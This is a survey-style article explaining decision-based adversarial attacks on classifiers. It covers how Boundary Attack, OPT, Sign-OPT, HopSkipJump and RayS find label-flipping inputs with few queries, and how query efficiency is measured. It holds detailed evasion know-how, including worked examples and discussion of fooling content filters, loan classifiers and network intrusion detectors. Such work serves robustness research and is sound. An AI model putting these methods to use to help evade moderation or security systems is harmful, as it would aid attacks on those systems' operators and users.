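# Query efficiency of decision-based adversarial attacks on image, tabular, network-traffic and other data

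## What is a decision-based attack, and what counts as a query?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "tiger cat" or "bus", a loan application "approve" or "reject", or a network connection "benign" or "malicious". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. Research picked up after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks and simpler models.

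A decision-based attack, which many papers call a hard-label attack, constructs adversarial examples using only the labels that a classifier returns. The attacker submits an input, reads the label, changes the input and submits it again. Each input together with its returned label counts as one query. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, identified these attacks as a distinct category and presented the first one that worked on deep neural networks trained on large collections of natural photographs. Because the attacker learns about the classifier only through queries, researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by counting them.

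An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the classifier must return a particular wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "bus" for the tiger cat. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong label.

### Levels of access

The difficulty of the attack depends mostly on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's structure and parameters and can calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input does most to push the classifier towards an error. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, but these include confidence scores. If a small change to a picture lowers its score for "tiger cat" from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker knows that the change helped.

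When the model returns only a label, both queries yield "tiger cat", and the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. The label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, the surface separating inputs that the model labels differently. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), this is why decision-based attacks have to confine their search to a narrow region around the boundary.

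Some real systems reveal only the model's decision. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) gives the examples of social-media content filters, which post or block an upload, and phone authentication and self-driving systems, where the attacker may hold the device but hardware protects the model inside it. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, uses the example of a face-recognition service that answers only "match" or "mismatch". Brendel and colleagues argued that real applications rarely expose scores, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still describes label-only access as the most realistic assumption.

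That is convincing for filters and locks, but less so for commercial image-analysis services, some of which return more than a label. The moderation service described in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* grades each picture with words such as "UNLIKELY", "POSSIBLE" and "LIKELY", which are coarser than a score but finer than a yes or no. Other services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to that setting and beat the earlier attacks designed for it, but did worse than the best label-only attacks. An attacker can ignore the extra scores, so the shortfall must come from how little work had gone into the setting.

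An attacker can also avoid most queries by building a surrogate model, attacking it with full knowledge, and sending the finished example to the real target. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) counts this "transfer" method as a type of decision-based attack. NIST lists it separately, as do Brendel and colleagues, who point out that decision-based attacks are simpler to apply and don't require knowledge of the model's architecture or, unlike transfer attacks, information about the training data.

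### The formal problem

Write x for the original input, x' for the altered one, f(x) for the label the classifier returns, and d for a measure of distance. The attacker wants to

minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') ≠ f(x) and x' ∈ X_valid,

where X_valid is the set of inputs that could actually occur. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which adapts decision-based attacks to tables of data, writes the condition in this form. An x' that meets it is feasible. For a targeted attack, f(x') = t replaces the middle condition, with t the chosen label.

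Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. An untargeted attack succeeds when the highest score among the other classes exceeds the original class's score. If the two scores are equal, the input lies on the decision boundary. In Chen and colleagues' formulation, a query reveals only the sign of the difference between these two scores, so the attacker gets at most one bit per query about a function that may depend on many thousands of numbers.

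The formulation also explains why these attacks tend to start from a misclassified input and move toward the original. Brendel and colleagues assume that the attacker already has some altered input, however badly distorted, that gets the wrong label. Random noise often works for an untargeted attack, and any picture of a bus works for turning the cat into a bus. The attack then brings that input closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. Some studies report the distance reached, while others fix a distance limit in advance and count the inputs for which the attack gets below it.

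For the distance d, image research mostly uses one of three measures. L0 counts how many features changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature. Take an input with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and compare two altered versions:

| Altered input | Changes | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
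| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.53, 0.20, 0.86) | +0.03, 0, −0.04 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.50, 0.20, 0.85) | 0, 0, −0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two rows are equally close under L2, but the lower row is closer under L0 and the upper row is closer under L-infinity. The "closest adversarial example" is therefore defined only for a given distance, and two attacks that minimise different distances are solving different problems.

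### Pictures and table rows

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs and the usual benchmark for attacks on image classifiers. An image at the common input size has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. They all have the same unit and range, 0 to 255, and each can change a little independently of the others. X_valid is therefore a box, and an attack can stay inside it by clipping values that fall outside that range.

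An image contains so many numbers that tiny changes to each can add up to a large L2 distance. If every colour value moves by 8 steps out of 255, the L-infinity distance on the 0-to-1 scale is about 0.03, but the L2 distance is about 12. Debenedetti and colleagues use an L2 distance of 10 as a goal for attacks on ImageNet pictures. An input with three features on the same scale can move an L2 distance of at most 1.73, so a limit of 10 taken from image research would not restrict an attack on it.

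A row in a table may mix different types of data, such as an income in euros, an age in years, an occupation from a fixed list and a date of birth. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on such data and sorts the feasibility rules by type. Some fields, such as blood group, cannot change. Each remaining field has a permitted type and range, so an age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120. Other rules relate fields to each other, for example by requiring total debt to equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt.

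Categories need a further step, because most classifiers work on numbers. The usual method is one-hot encoding, which gives each possible category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An employment field with the options employed, self-employed and unemployed becomes three columns, and an employed applicant has [1, 0, 0]. A field with seventy options becomes seventy columns. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, notes that the encoding can greatly increase the number of dimensions and affects how many features an attack alters.

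Here is an invented loan application, before and after the kind of small change to every number that would be harmless in a photograph:

| Field | Original | Altered | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 42,000 | 42,300 | None |
| Mortgage debt | 90,000 | 90,400 | None on its own |
| Credit-card debt | 4,000 | 3,900 | None on its own |
| Total debt | 94,000 | 93,800 | The two debts add up to 94,300 |
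| Dependants | 2 | 2.04 | Not a whole number |
| Employment | [1, 0, 0] | [0.97, 0.02, 0.01] | Not a category |

No such applicant can exist. A classifier will still label the row, because it only does arithmetic on the columns, and a careless experimenter will count a wrong label as a successful attack.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran HopSkipJump, a widely used decision-based attack designed for images, on records of network connections. One field, "State", was one-hot encoded, so its columns should hold only 0 or 1, but the attack produced values up to 247,739. When they repaired the finished records, rounding where necessary and keeping only the largest entry in each category, the share of records whose label changed fell from 81.8% to 42.9%. Repair moves the record to a different point, which may lie on the wrong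 side of the decision boundary, and the attacker needs another query to find out.

Distance is also harder to interpret in a table. Switching from one category to another changes two one-hot columns, so L2 jumps by 1.41, with no valid value in between. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that changing a numerical field may fool the same classifier at a much smaller L2 distance. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, argue that L2 and L-infinity make sense only if every feature is numeric and on a common scale, while L0 at least reflects the effort of altering separate facts about a person or a connection. But even L0 can mislead. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field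 has changed, but if the bank's classifier now rejects the application, that decision may well be correct.

Finally, the row often only summarizes something else. A phishing detector may represent a web page as a list of measurements, such as the percentage of links that lead nowhere. Researchers call the list the feature space and the page itself the problem space. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes an altered row in which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Nobody can build that page, so an attack that ends with that row has produced nothing usable.

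### What one query is

For an online image service, a query is one call to its programming interface (API), which takes an image and returns a label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) and most of the image literature use this threat model. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote, a rate at which 10,000 queries take under six minutes. Apple, by contrast, allows only five failed face or fingerprint matches before a device demands a passcode, so an attack that needs thousands of attempts would fail there even if it succeeds in the laboratory.

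On a social media site, a query is an upload, and the answer is whether the picture appears. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if it is put in the class that the classifier is meant to catch. A flagged upload can lead to a suspended account, while an ordinary one has almost no consequences for the sender.

In practice, a query to a loan classifier is a loan application, and the label is the lender's decision. An attacker who wants a hundred labels has to file a hundred applications with slightly different incomes or debts, under one name or several. A lender that offers instant online quotes is closer to an API. Experiments on loan data rarely model any of this, and usually submit rows straight to the classifier and count each row as a query.

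Network traffic is the most awkward case. Many intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for attacks, classify flows. A flow is a record of one connection, with features such as its duration or the number of bytes sent. A single query to such a system is a whole connection, because the attacker sends real traffic rather than the record, and the defender's equipment computes the features from it. To raise a flow's duration, for example, the attacker has to make the malicious program pause.

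Nor does the detector report back to the sender. Its alerts go to the network's administrators. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) suggests that the attacker can infer the verdict from indirect signs, such as whether an acknowledgement packet comes back. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) is more sceptical. It identifies three situations in which the attacker could observe the outcome directly:

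- the detector is connected to a system that automatically blocks what it detects, and the attacker knows this;
- the attacker has got into the detector's logs or console, which is unlikely;
- the defender uses a commercial product, and the attacker buys a copy to test in private.

Otherwise the attacker has to wait for a human operator to react. Sending many probes quickly can set off alarms, so a cautious attacker may have to spread them over days or weeks. On this account, the most realistic attacker gets no feedback at all. Yet the same work surveyed the literature up to March 2021 and found that every study that queried a detector assumed the attacker sees every answer. Query counts for network traffic rest on that assumption, which is generous to the attacker.

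Most of the published experiments use one of two open-source libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which include ready-made versions of the main attacks. The researcher gives the library a classifier running on the same computer, and a query is one input passed to that classifier. Every query returns an output, and there is no risk of an account being suspended.

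## How do the attacks work, and where do their queries go?

Most decision-based attacks start from an input that the classifier already mislabels and find where the line from that input to the original crosses the decision boundary. They then repeatedly look for a direction in which the boundary lies closer to the original, step that way, and locate the boundary again. The distance to the original shrinks over the rounds, and the attacker can stop at any time with an input that fools the classifier, though early ones may look badly distorted.

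Debenedetti and colleagues divide each round into three tasks: locating the boundary, choosing a new direction and choosing the step size. They observe that attacks carry out nearly all of this work with two operations. A label check uses a single query to find which side of the boundary a point is on. A distance search uses a series of queries along a line to measure the distance to the boundary.

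The usual distance search is a binary search along the line between the original input and a misclassified one. The attacker queries the midpoint. If the midpoint is misclassified, the boundary lies between it and the original. Otherwise, the boundary lies in the other half. Each query halves the stretch that could contain the boundary, so k queries narrow it to 1/2^k of the line's length. Ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and each further tenfold gain in precision takes three or four more queries.

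Many attacks search along a line to a precision of about 0.001. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that real image services accept only 8-bit images, whose colour values change in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. On a line of length 1, a binary search reaches that precision in eight queries, and searching more finely would waste queries on such a service.

Binary search also assumes that the line crosses the boundary once. If the line leaves the original's class, re-enters it and leaves again, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest. An attack can address this by moving outward in small steps until the label first changes, then running a binary search within the last step, but this takes more queries.

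Chen and colleagues start an untargeted attack by blending noise into the original image until the label changes, rather than starting from pure noise. Brendel and colleagues reported that their results depended little on the starting point, but Chen and colleagues suspected that a targeted attack could get trapped in a poor local minimum if it started from an arbitrary image of the target class.

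### Random moves and resets

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack is a random walk. Suppose the current input has the wrong label and lies 10 units from the original. The attack moves sideways by drawing random noise, scaling it to a fraction of that distance, say 1 unit, and adjusting the result so that the new input is still 10 units from the original. It then checks the label. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the input slightly closer to the original, say by 0.1 units, and checks again. It discards any move that restores the correct label.

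The attack adapts both step sizes to the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways move, about half of those moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary bends at that scale and the attack takes smaller sideways steps. If half or more do, it takes larger ones. The attack shrinks the inward step when it fails too often, and the walk has converged when that step approaches zero.

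This is slow, as a rough calculation shows. If half of the sideways moves and half of the inward moves succeed, each successful round takes six queries on average and shortens the distance by 1% in the example above. Halving the distance then takes 69 successful rounds, or a little over 400 queries. In practice, progress slows further because the inward step has to get smaller as the input approaches the original. Chen and colleagues identify the rejected moves as one source of the inefficiency. Failed moves also carry information about where the boundary lies, but the walk barely uses it.

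Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, designed the Pointwise attack to change as few pixels as possible, which means minimising L0. The attack does not follow the boundary. It first adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the classifier makes a mistake. It then resets the changed pixels to their original values one at a time, keeping each reset only if the label is still wrong. It makes repeated passes until no remaining pixel can be reset without restoring the correct label.

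Each attempted reset takes one query to check the label, and the attack does no distance searches. With k changed features, a single pass takes k queries. Since another pass is worthwhile only if the last one reset something, the total cannot exceed k + (k − 1) + ... + 1, or k(k + 1)/2. For 20 changed features, the attack uses between 20 and 210 queries after the starting point. The result is only a local minimum, because resetting two features together might have worked where resetting either alone did not.

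In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras adapted Pointwise to network flows by replacing the salt-and-pepper noise with Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns pixels black or white, and those values have no obvious counterpart in a field such as the time between packets. But Gaussian noise changes every feature it is applied to, so the attack may start with more features to reset.

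### Turning labels into distances

With no scores to optimise, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, searched over directions instead of inputs. For a direction θ from the original input x, they define the distance to the boundary as

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x).

The double bars denote the L2 length of a vector. The attack, OPT, looks for the θ that minimizes g(θ). Turning θ slightly usually changes g(θ) slightly, even though the label changes abruptly. This holds for many classifiers that have no useful gradient. Cheng and colleagues also used OPT against gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify by combining many yes-or-no rules.

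OPT estimates the slope of g by finite differences. It draws random directions u₁, ..., u_q, nudges θ a little along each, and measures how much the distance changes:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ [(g(θ + βuᵢ) − g(θ)) / β] uᵢ

θ ← θ − ηĝ

Here β is the size of the nudge, set to 0.005, and η is the step size. The attack averages over q = 20 directions because a single direction gave a very noisy estimate in high dimensions. It runs a distance search for each value of g and for each step size it tries.

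To keep the searches short, OPT starts from the previous distance and moves out or in by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points, then halves the gap. The searches must also be precise, because the formula divides the difference between two distances by 0.005, so an error of 0.001 in one distance becomes an error of 0.2 in the estimated slope. At ten queries per search, 20 directions use 200 queries before the attack takes a step, and each search may need more than ten.

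Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, kept the same objective and replaced the expensive measurement with a label check. The attack already knows g(θ), the distance to the boundary in the current direction. It turns to a nudged direction, goes out exactly that far and submits the point:

sᵢ = +1 if f(x + g(θ)(θ + εuᵢ)/‖θ + εuᵢ‖) = f(x), and −1 otherwise.

The small number ε plays the part that β plays in OPT. If the point has the wrong label, the boundary must be nearer in the new direction, and sᵢ is −1. If it still has the original label, the new direction is worse, and sᵢ is +1. (This again assumes that each line crosses the boundary once nearby.) The update uses only those signs:

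ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sᵢuᵢ

θ ← θ − ηĝ

Cheng and colleagues chose Q = 200 directions per step after testing values on a small set of examples. Fewer directions gave a noisier estimate and slower convergence, while more required too many queries per step. The choice did not affect the attack's final result. With roughly the number of queries OPT uses for 20 directions, Sign-OPT gets cruder information about 200. In their experiments, Sign-OPT needed a fifth to a tenth as many queries as earlier attacks.

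Each sign restricts what the true gradient could be. A variant called SVM-OPT tries to get more information from the same queries by solving for a vector that agrees with all the signs, but it performed about the same as the simple average. Most of the saving seems to come from the one-query check, since adding that check to a different optimiser, ZO-SignSGD, also cut its query count.

### HopSkipJump

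Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump rests on nearly the same idea, but it probes around a point on the boundary instead of turning a line that starts at the original. Let xₜ be the current point, just on the misclassified side of the boundary, in round t. The attack draws B random directions uᵢ of length 1, takes a short step δ along each and reads the label:

φᵢ = +1 if f(xₜ + δuᵢ) ≠ f(x), and −1 otherwise.

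It then averages the directions, weighted by the answers:

∇̂ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)uᵢ, with φ̄ the mean of the φᵢ.

Directions that keep the wrong label count positively and the others count negatively. Their components along the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves an arrow pointing roughly straight away from the boundary into the misclassified region. Subtracting φ̄ helps when xₜ lies slightly inside that region, so that more than half of the probes return the wrong label. The attack then moves along the arrow and pulls the result back toward the original:

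x̃ = xₜ + ξ ∇̂/‖∇̂‖

xₜ₊₁ = αx + (1 − α)x̃

The step size ξ starts at ‖xₜ − x‖/√t, and the attack halves it until the model misclassifies x̃. A binary search then chooses α, the share of the original in the mixture, so that xₜ₊₁ lies just on the misclassified side of the boundary. These formulas are for L2. The L-infinity version moves every feature by the same amount, using only the signs in ∇̂, and clips the features back toward the original instead of moving along a straight line.

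Round t uses B = 100√t probes, so the first round uses 100 and the fourth uses 200. Later rounds need a better estimate because there is less room for improvement.

The probes work only if the distance search places xₜ close enough to the boundary. With D features, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√D along any given line, so a probe of length δ moves about δ/√D toward or away from the boundary. If xₜ is much further inside than that, almost every probe returns the same label and the average is mostly noise. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/D of the length of the line being searched and the search precision to 1/D^1.5 of it, which is about how far a probe moves toward or away from the boundary. For an image with 150,528 numbers, this precision takes 26 queries per search instead of ten.

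Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump performed about equally well on small images. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended a little closer to the original image. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger variance of HopSkipJump's estimate.

### One HopSkipJump iteration by hand

In an invented example, a classifier takes two features, each between 0 and 1. It returns "approve" if the first feature plus twice the second exceeds 1, and "reject" otherwise. The attacker does not know this rule. The original input is (0.2, 0.1), which the classifier rejects, and the attacker has already found that (0.9, 0.2) gets "approve".

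The formulas for precision and probe length suit images. With two features both would come to about 0.35, which is far too coarse, so this example uses a precision of 0.001 and a probe length of 0.05. It also uses six probes instead of 100. This is every query in the first iteration:

| Query | Purpose | Point submitted | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Distance search | (0.5500, 0.1500) | reject |
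| 2 | Distance search | (0.7250, 0.1750) | approve |
| 3 | Distance search | (0.6375, 0.1625) | reject |
| 4 | Distance search | (0.6813, 0.1688) | approve |
| 5 | Distance search | (0.6594, 0.1656) | reject |
| 6 | Distance search | (0.6703, 0.1672) | approve |
| 7 | Distance search | (0.6648, 0.1664) | reject |
| 8 | Distance search | (0.6676, 0.1668) | approve |
| 9 | Distance search | (0.6662, 0.1666) | reject |
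| 10 | Distance search | (0.6669, 0.1667) | approve |
| 11 | Probe along (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6969, 0.2067) | approve |
| 12 | Probe along (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6369, 0.2067) | approve |
| 13 | Probe along (0.96, −0.28) | (0.7149, 0.1527) | approve |
| 14 | Probe along (0.8, 0.6) | (0.7069, 0.1967) | approve |
| 15 | Probe along (0, −1) | (0.6669, 0.1167) | reject |
| 16 | Probe along (−0.96, −0.28) | (0.6189, 0.1527) | reject |
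| 17 | Step | (0.9663, 0.5311) | approve |

The first ten queries locate the boundary between the original and (0.9, 0.2). The last of them to return "approve", (0.6669, 0.1667), becomes the current point, which lies 0.472 from the original.

Of the six probes, four return "approve" and two return "reject", so φ̄ = (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. Each "approve" direction gets a weight of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each "reject" direction gets −1 − 1/3 = −4/3. Adding the weighted directions and dividing by 5 gives (0.491, 0.597), or (0.635, 0.773) after scaling to length 1. The direction pointing directly away from the boundary is (0.447, 0.894), so the estimate from six labels is within 13 degrees of it.

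In the first round the step size equals the current distance, 0.472. Query 17 tests the point that far along the estimated direction and gets "approve", so the step doesn't need to be halved. With a straight boundary, the full step always works if the estimated direction is roughly right, but with a curved one a long step can land back in the original class.

The new point is 0.879 from the original, almost twice as far away as before. The second iteration starts with another distance search, which uses ten queries along the line from the original to this point and reduces the distance to 0.325, at (0.4829, 0.2592). The nearest point on the boundary is (0.32, 0.34), at a distance of 0.268, so one iteration has removed almost three quarters of the avoidable distance.

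The iteration took 17 queries, six of which were probes. With the 100 probes that Chen and colleagues use, it would have taken 111 queries, and about 90% of them would have been probes. OPT would have needed about 60 queries to measure the distance along six directions to the same precision.

### Searching over signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate gradients. It minimises the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which measures only the largest change to any feature, so changing every other feature by the same amount does not increase it. Earlier work had found that strong attacks with access to the gradient mostly end up changing every feature by the full permitted amount. RayS therefore considers only directions made of +1s and −1s, which specify whether each feature goes up or down.

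RayS keeps the best direction and the distance to the boundary along it. To try an alternative, it flips some of that direction's signs and submits the point at the current best distance in the new direction. If the label is still correct, the boundary there is no closer, and RayS drops the direction after one query. If the label is wrong, the new direction is better, and RayS runs a binary search to find the shorter distance. Sign-OPT makes nearly the same check but uses the answer as one vote among 200, whereas RayS accepts or rejects the direction immediately.

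In the toy classifier above, moving along (1, 1) raises both features together, and the label changes when each has risen by 0.2. RayS takes ten queries to measure that distance. With two features there are only three other directions, and RayS rules out each with one query, so it has identified the best of its four directions after 13 queries.

An ImageNet picture has 2^150,528 such directions, too many to try them all. RayS instead flips whole blocks, starting with the entire picture, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, doubling the number of blocks at each stage. Large blocks are useful because neighbouring pixels often need to move the same way. Even if every flip took only one query, the stages up to 4,096 blocks would use 8,191 of the 10,000 queries that Chen and Gu allowed, so RayS never reaches blocks smaller than about 18 numbers and its pattern stays coarse. The columns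 of a table have no such natural neighbours, so blocks of them would depend on how someone happened to order the columns.

Given enough queries, the version of RayS that flips one sign at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, though flipping several signs together may still give a better one. RayS has no step size or probe length to tune, but it works only for untargeted attacks under L-infinity.

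### Where the queries go

Debenedetti and colleagues counted the operations in one iteration of five of these attacks. They also ran the attacks on 500 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and recorded the share of queries each operation used. In the table, "check" means a label check, "search" means a distance search, k is the number of probes or directions, and m is the average number of step-size searches.

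| Attack | Locate boundary | Choose direction | Choose step | Queries in label checks | Queries in distance searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack (L2) | k checks | random, no queries | 1 check | 100% | 0% |
| OPT (L2) | 1 search | k searches | m searches | 2% | 98% |
| Sign-OPT (L2) | 1 search | k checks | m searches | 77% | 23% |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 1 search | k checks | 1 search | 93% | 7% |
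| HopSkipJump (L-infinity) | 1 search | k checks | 1 search | 92% | 8% |
| RayS (L-infinity) | 1 search | flip signs, no queries | 1 check | 36% | 64% |

Pointwise was not in their comparison. By its design, all of its resets are label checks.

The table counts HopSkipJump's step as a distance search because the attack may halve the step several times, but the step often takes a single query, as in the worked example. RayS runs its distance search only after a successful check, so most of its iterations use fewer queries than the table suggests. If each search takes ten queries and searches make up 64% of the total, between one in five and one in six flips succeeded.

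The shares also depend on how long the attack runs. Debenedetti and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,000 flagged queries, which on ImageNet are queries that returned the original label. HopSkipJump uses more probes in each successive round while its searches stay about the same length, so a longer run would push its share of label checks above 93%.

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both estimate a direction from labels. Sign-OPT spends 77% of its queries on this estimate and HopSkipJump spends 93%, mostly because they choose a step differently. Sign-OPT measures the distance to the decision boundary again for every step size it tries. If it uses 200 queries per iteration to estimate the direction, the 23% spent on these searches is about 60 queries, or six searches of ten queries each. HopSkipJump only needs to find a step that keeps the wrong label.

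Neither kind of query is inherently more efficient. A binary search of ten queries yields ten bits about one direction, while ten label checks yield up to ten bits spread over ten directions. When the attacker needs a rough estimate of a gradient in thousands of dimensions, ten rough answers are usually more useful than one precise answer, which explains Sign-OPT's advantage over OPT. But the Boundary Attack uses only label checks and still needs many more queries than HopSkipJump, because it discards most of its answers, whereas HopSkipJump averages them. RayS uses most of its queries for distance searches, yet it is among the most query-efficient attacks on images because it runs each search only after a label check has shown that the search will find an improvement.

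The split between probes and distance searches matters more for running time and flagged uploads than for the total number of queries. An attacker can submit the probes in one round of HopSkipJump as a batch because they do not depend on each other, while each query in a binary search has to wait for the previous answer. Distance searches are also easier to redesign when an attacker needs to avoid some answers more than others, as with flagged uploads.

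Later attacks mostly rearrange the same two operations. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at an approximate boundary distance, which avoids measuring both precisely. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* combines Sign-OPT's one-query check with momentum, so each step also uses the directions of earlier steps.

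## How is the efficiency of an attack measured?

Papers that introduce a decision-based attack usually claim that it is more query-efficient than earlier ones. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, for example, reports that its attacks beat 13 others. Such a claim involves the number of queries, the distance between the altered input and the original, and the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds. Researchers fix one or two of these and measure another, and their choice can change which attack looks best.

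In an invented example, an attack runs on five images. The table gives the smallest L2 distance the attack has reached on each image after a given number of queries. The attack succeeds on an image once that distance is 10 or less.

| Image | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 22 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
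| D | 35 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| E | 60 | 52 | 45 | 38 |

If the attacker checks the distance only at these four points, image A takes 500 queries, B takes 1,000, C takes 2,000 and D takes 5,000. The attack fails on E. The same results yield all of the usual measures:

| Measure | Question it answers | Result here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median queries to reach a distance of 10 | How many queries does a typical image take? | 2,000 |
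| Median distance after 1,000 queries | How close does the attack get on a typical image? | 16 |
| Success rate within 1,000 queries | What share of images can the attack fool on this budget? | 40% |
| Success rate plotted against queries | How does that share grow with the budget? | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% |
| Mean queries over successes, within 5,000 queries | How many queries did the fooled images take? | 2,125 |

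The curve in the fourth row is the most informative because it shows both the success rate for any budget and the median number of queries. It depends on the distance limit. Without a limit, the success rate would reach 100% almost immediately, because these attacks usually start from an input that the model already misclassifies.

Researchers who study optimisation algorithms face the same choice. COCO is a platform for comparing programs that search for the minimum of an unknown function, as an attack searches for the smallest distance. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) distinguish between fixing a target and counting the evaluations needed to reach it, and fixing a budget and measuring the result. They prefer fixed targets because the counts have a clear meaning. If one attack needs 500 queries to reach a distance of 10 and another needs 3,500, the first is seven times faster.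 If they instead reach distances of 5 and 10 after 1,000 queries, we can't tell whether the second needs another hundred queries or another ten thousand to reach 5. A fixed budget is more useful when the attacked system limits the number of queries, such as a phone that allows only five failed face matches.

Failed runs complicate measurements that use a fixed target. According to *COCO* (2016), a companion paper on the platform, the number of evaluations a failed run would need to reach the target is undefined, and the number it used is only a lower bound. Image E would need more than 5,000 queries, and perhaps no number would be enough. The median can still be calculated if more than half of the runs succeed, but calculating a mean requires a number for every run, so researchers often leave the failures out.

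### Why the mean over successes misleads

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 13 decision-based and 16 score-based attacks on image classifiers. It reports the success rate and the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. In a plot of untargeted decision-based attacks, it counts any attack that exceeds 10,000 queries as a failure.

A cutoff like this distorts the mean over successes. In the example above, that mean is 2,125 queries with a budget of 5,000. With a budget of 1,000, the attack succeeds only on A and B, and the mean falls to 750. The attack then looks almost three times as efficient, although its first 1,000 queries are the same and it succeeds on only half as many images.

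A better measure includes the queries spent on failures. Suppose an attacker has many inputs and needs any one of them to get through, like a spammer with many versions of an advertisement. Let p be the probability that the attack succeeds on an input, q_s the mean number of queries when it succeeds and q_f the mean when it fails. On average, the attacker goes through (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so the expected cost per success is

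q_s + q_f(1 − p)/p = (p q_s + (1 − p) q_f) / p.

With experimental data, this is the total number of queries, including those from failed runs, divided by the number of successful runs. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes the same calculation in COCO and notes that it allows comparisons between algorithms with different success rates.

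Here are two invented attacks:

| | Success probability p | Mean queries on success | Mean queries on failure | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attack | 0.9 | 2,000 | 10,000 | (1,800 + 1,000) / 0.9 ≈ 3,111 |
| Second attack | 0.6 | 200 | 500 | (120 + 200) / 0.6 ≈ 533 |

The first attack needs ten times as many queries as the second if we count only successful runs, and a little under six times as many if we include failed runs. If the second attack's success probability fell to 0.1, its mean over successful runs could still be 200 queries, but it would need 4,700 queries per success, more than the first attack needs.

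The formula suits the spammer better than someone who wants one particular loan application approved. That person cannot switch to an easier application, so they may prefer the first attack, with its 90% chance of success. Repeating an attack on the same input may not help much. Zheng and colleagues found images on which every attack either failed or needed a very large number of queries, and their visualisations suggest that these images lie far from the decision boundary.

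To compare how hard different classifiers are to attack, Zheng and colleagues divide the mean number of queries in successful attacks by the success rate. This ratio, q_s/p, equals the total number of queries per success only if failed attacks use as many queries on average as successful ones. Failed attacks usually use more, because they tend to continue until their query budget runs out. For the two attacks in the table, the ratio is 2,222 and 333, both too low.

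### What the count leaves out

Some query counts omit the queries used to find a starting point. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* argues that a poor initial direction is difficult to correct with fewer than 100 queries. Fifty queries used to find a starting point would be negligible in a budget of 10,000 but half of a budget of 100. Results can also leave out inputs for which the attack finds no starting point, as Zheng and colleagues did in their plot of queries per image.

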